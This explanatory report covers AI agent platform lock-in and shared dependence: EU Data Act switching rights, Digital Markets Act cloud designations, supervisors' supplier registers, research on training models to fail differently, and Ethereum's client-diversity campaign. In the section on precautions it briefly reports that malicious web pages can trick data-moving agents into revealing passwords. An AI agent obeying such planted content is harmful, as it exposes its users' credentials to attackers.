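Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to switch providers. The law reduces lock-in that comes from fees, contract terms and withheld data. A provider may require no more than two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify a delay on technical grounds. Customers then have at least 30 days to retrieve their data.

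In December 2026, providers may still charge for switching, but no more than it costs them. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for it at all. Nordqvist points out that customers will still have to pay for testing, for rebuilding features and for running two systems during the move. They may also owe a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

Ending switching fees will do little to reduce the cost of replacing an invoice agent. Ten million scanned invoices of 100 kilobytes each take up about 1,000 gigabytes. At a typical list price of 9 cents a gigabyte, moving them out of a cloud costs $90, out of a total switching cost of $400,000. The law does less for companies that use two clouds in parallel, because providers may still charge them the cost of transferring data between the two.

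Whether the EU Data Act applies to an agent platform depends on what the customer is buying. The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that it probably covers a model that businesses use through a metered API, because they are in effect renting computing power. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary consumer chatbot. European Commission guidance excludes music streaming because customers are buying music, and chatbot users are similarly buying answers. A business platform on which customers configure their own agents is more like the API. A ready-made agent for processing invoices, with few settings, might or might not be covered.

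Neither the Data Act's definitions nor its chapter on switching mentions agent memory, instructions or workflows. This table shows what the definitions seem to imply if the law covers the platform.

| Part of the agent | Can the customer take it? |
|---|---|
| Invoices, drafts and clerks' corrections | Yes, as data that the customer put in or that its use produced |
| Memory of vendors and past cases | Probably, except for anything that is the supplier's trade secret |
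| Instructions the customer wrote | Probably |
| The supplier's own hidden instructions | Probably not |
| Workflows and permissions | Probably the customer's settings, but not the supplier's software that runs them |
| A model fine-tuned on the customer's examples | Probably the examples, but not the model |

The law's definition of exportable data includes "output data", so the customer's own drafts and decisions should be exportable, even though Gauci says that the law gives no access to model outputs.

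A right to export memory doesn't guarantee that another agent can use it. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, have to help customers get comparable results from a new service when they switch. Other providers must offer open interfaces and export data in a common machine-readable format. An agent supplier could therefore comply by handing over a file of 5,000 remembered facts that no rival's agent can interpret properly.

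Neither the Commission nor the Council has settled whether customers can leave a fixed-term contract early or can only demand their data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. A company with $240,000 left to pay on its contract might therefore get its data out within three months and still owe the full amount.

A proposed amendment to the EU Data Act would weaken the switching rules for some older contracts. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the amendment would exempt standard services that a provider has largely adapted for one customer, and non-infrastructure services from smaller providers. Both exemptions would cover only contracts made on or before 12 September 2025, and the ban on switching charges would still apply. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)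 announced on 21 October that member governments had agreed a position on the wider package, but the package was not yet law.

The EU's Digital Markets Act places stricter duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services many businesses need to reach customers. In June 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeeper services. It cited lock-in and high switching costs, and called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in cloud purchases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. Maruccia explains in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* that gatekeepers must provide data portability and interoperability or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

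These duties don't yet bind either company's cloud business. The decision was still a draft at the start of October, and the Commission planned to adopt it in November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). Companies have six months to comply once designated, so a November decision would bind them only from May 2027. The Digital Markets Act also has no category for AI models as such, so a designation for cloud services might not cover a developer that sells its agents directly.

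### Monitoring shared dependence

A bank can't see how many other banks would fail with it if one of its AI suppliers failed. Financial authorities have begun to collect this information. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to have tested exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. In November 2025, European supervisors used the registers to name 19 suppliers for direct oversight. The list included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

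A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may appear in such a register mainly as a customer of Amazon. Supervisors could then overlook how many banks depend on the same model. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked about models directly in a 2024 survey of British financial firms. The three model providers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of mentions, up from 18% in 2022. These shares measure how often firms named a provider rather than how much work its models do.

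In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, set out possible indicators for monitoring AI, including how critical a service is and how easily firms could replace it. It found that authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring. British law lets the Treasury place critical suppliers under direct oversight, but the Treasury had not named any by January 2026.

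Lists of suppliers don't show whether firms are making the same decisions. For hiring, Bommasani and colleagues propose that government agencies monitor monoculture. An agency with records from several employers could count the applicants rejected by all of them, which checks on individual employers can't reveal. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and new ways for independent researchers to get data.

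The researchers' work depended on the cooperation of one supplier, Pymetrics. It agreed that it could not edit or veto their findings, but their access to its data ended on 31 December 2025. An agency with the power to demand records wouldn't need such an agreement, though it would have to protect sensitive data about millions of applicants. The agency might also be a customer of the companies it monitored. As of May 2023, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one supplier, HireVue.

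### Training models to fail differently

Monitoring can find shared mistakes but not remove them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether developers can train several models on one set of records without the models all failing the same people. Its results are mathematical and apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer someone a loan.

Some mistakes come from chance during training, such as the random numbers a model starts with. If a different start would often have given the right answer, lenders can train several models on the same records with different starts. The chance that every model gets a person wrong then shrinks quickly as the number of models grows, provided the training method is stable. A method is stable if, for a given start, training on a different sample of records rarely changes the model's answer about a person.

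Suppose a model has a 5% chance of misjudging a particular applicant, and retraining it from the same starting point on different records would change its answer at most once in 10,000 times. For at least 99% of possible sets of records, three models trained this way on the same set have at most a 0.13% chance of all failing the applicant. With separate records, the chance would be 0.0125% (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). That much stability requires far more data than giving each lender its own records, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate records unless stability is needed for another reason.

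Other mistakes occur because the records lack the necessary information. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 has an unusual layout. A random sample of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of containing none of these, in which case every model trained on that sample will lack the same evidence. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 invoices. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models in such cases gives "false security" unless the models have independent data.

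Splitting a fixed set of training records between two models can produce fewer shared failures than training one model on all of them and using it twice, though each model may be slightly less accurate alone. The proof assumes that some available rule gets every case right, which is rarely true of real lending. Splitting the data would also be hard with the leading language models, because their developers train on much of the same public text. A company can more easily collect its own invoices, especially unusual ones, and test both suppliers' agents on them.

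### Ethereum's campaign against a dominant program

Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether, has tried to break up a monoculture. Thousands of operators run the network with programs called clients, which several independent teams write to one public specification. An operator needs one client to process transactions and another to vote on which transactions are valid. Operators must deposit money to vote, and the network treats a record as final once operators holding two thirds of the deposits agree on it.

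A serious bug in a client is more dangerous when more operators use that client. If those operators hold less than a third of the deposits, the others can carry on without them. Above a third, the bug can stop the network from making any record final. Above two thirds, it can make a false record final, and the operators who voted for that record may lose much of their deposits.

Developers and volunteers published each client's share, wrote guides to switching and pressed the largest operators to change. The shares in this table are estimates, because operators don't have to disclose which clients they use.

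| Client | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Prysm, which handles votes | About two thirds in early 2022 | About a fifth in late 2025 |
| Geth, which processes transactions | About 84% in January 2024 | About half in 2025 |

The campaign probably caused much of the change, though the other clients were also improving. In January 2024, a bug disabled Nethermind, a rival to Geth that about 8% of operators used. People asked what the same bug would have done in Geth. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that had relied on Geth alone, began moving some of its operations to Nethermind.

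In December 2025, a bug in Prysm, one of Ethereum's voting clients, cut participation in votes to about 75%. The network kept making records final because participation stayed above the required two thirds. It would have stopped doing so if Prysm had still had its larger 2022 share. But Lighthouse, another voting client, had by then grown to about half of the network, so a similar bug there could have stopped records from becoming final.

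Ethereum also uses fines to discourage some kinds of shared failure. If operators with 1% of the deposits vote for two conflicting records at around the same time, each loses about 3% of its deposit, but if operators with a third of the deposits do so, they can lose their entire deposits. An insurer could similarly charge companies more if many of its other clients use the same agent platform.

Agents are harder to diversify than Ethereum's clients. Correct clients must all give the same result for every transaction, so an operator can replace one with another without changing the outcome. Replacing one good invoice agent with another can change which invoices get flagged, because the two may reasonably differ on what looks suspicious.

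### When precautions do harm

If 1,000 companies each spend $60,000 a year on a second agent, together they spend $60 million a year. That is worthwhile if it prevents a $1 billion loss at least about once every 17 years, but nobody knows how often such losses would occur. A company whose agent only drafts routine emails could reasonably decide against a second one.

A second supplier also needs access to the company's mailbox and ledger, which gives attackers another way in. Agents that move data between suppliers can add to this risk. Marro and Torr warn that malicious web pages can trick such agents into revealing passwords, and that people who only supervise automated work are less able to step in when it fails. They also warn that companies could become locked in to the software that translates between suppliers.

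Standards can preserve early mistakes. In 2009, the main phone makers agreed with the European Commission to adopt chargers based on micro-USB. The agreement was voluntary, so manufacturers could move to the better USB-C connector, which EU law later made compulsory. If the law had required micro-USB in 2009, the change might have taken much longer. A compulsory format for agent memory could cause the same problem, since developers are still working out what an agent should remember. According to the OECD, common standards can also strengthen an early leader if its products make up the ecosystem around those standards.

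Rules can also favour large suppliers. If complying costs $1 million a year, it takes 10% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.1% for one that earns $1 billion. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though some persisted in advertising. Exempting small suppliers reduces this problem but leaves their customers with weaker rights.

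These costs are a reason to start with measures that are useful even if no platform becomes entrenched, such as tests and exports. But the OECD warns that acting late can let concentration become too established to reverse easily, and Marro and Torr criticise existing interoperability laws as narrow and slow.

Diversity can also slow repairs. If ten suppliers' agents share a flaw, ten companies have to fix it, and the slowest company's customers stay exposed until it does. A single supplier that hosts its agent can protect everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. Central control is particularly useful when a fault is obvious, the repair is urgent and the supplier loses money until it acts, but much less useful when the supplier denies the fault, as the Post Office did with Horizon.

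Separate operators can also act quickly if delay costs them money. Many Prysm operators applied a workaround within hours because they lost income with every vote they missed. The owners of the Ollama servers that went without security updates had no such incentive.

Customers may want to be able to refuse a supplier's updates, but then they could also refuse repairs. A supplier could send security fixes to everyone immediately and give customers a few weeks to test changes to the agent's behaviour before adopting them. But security fixes and behaviour changes are hard to separate in an AI model. For example, an update that makes an invoice agent better at rejecting forgeries may also make it reject more genuine invoices.
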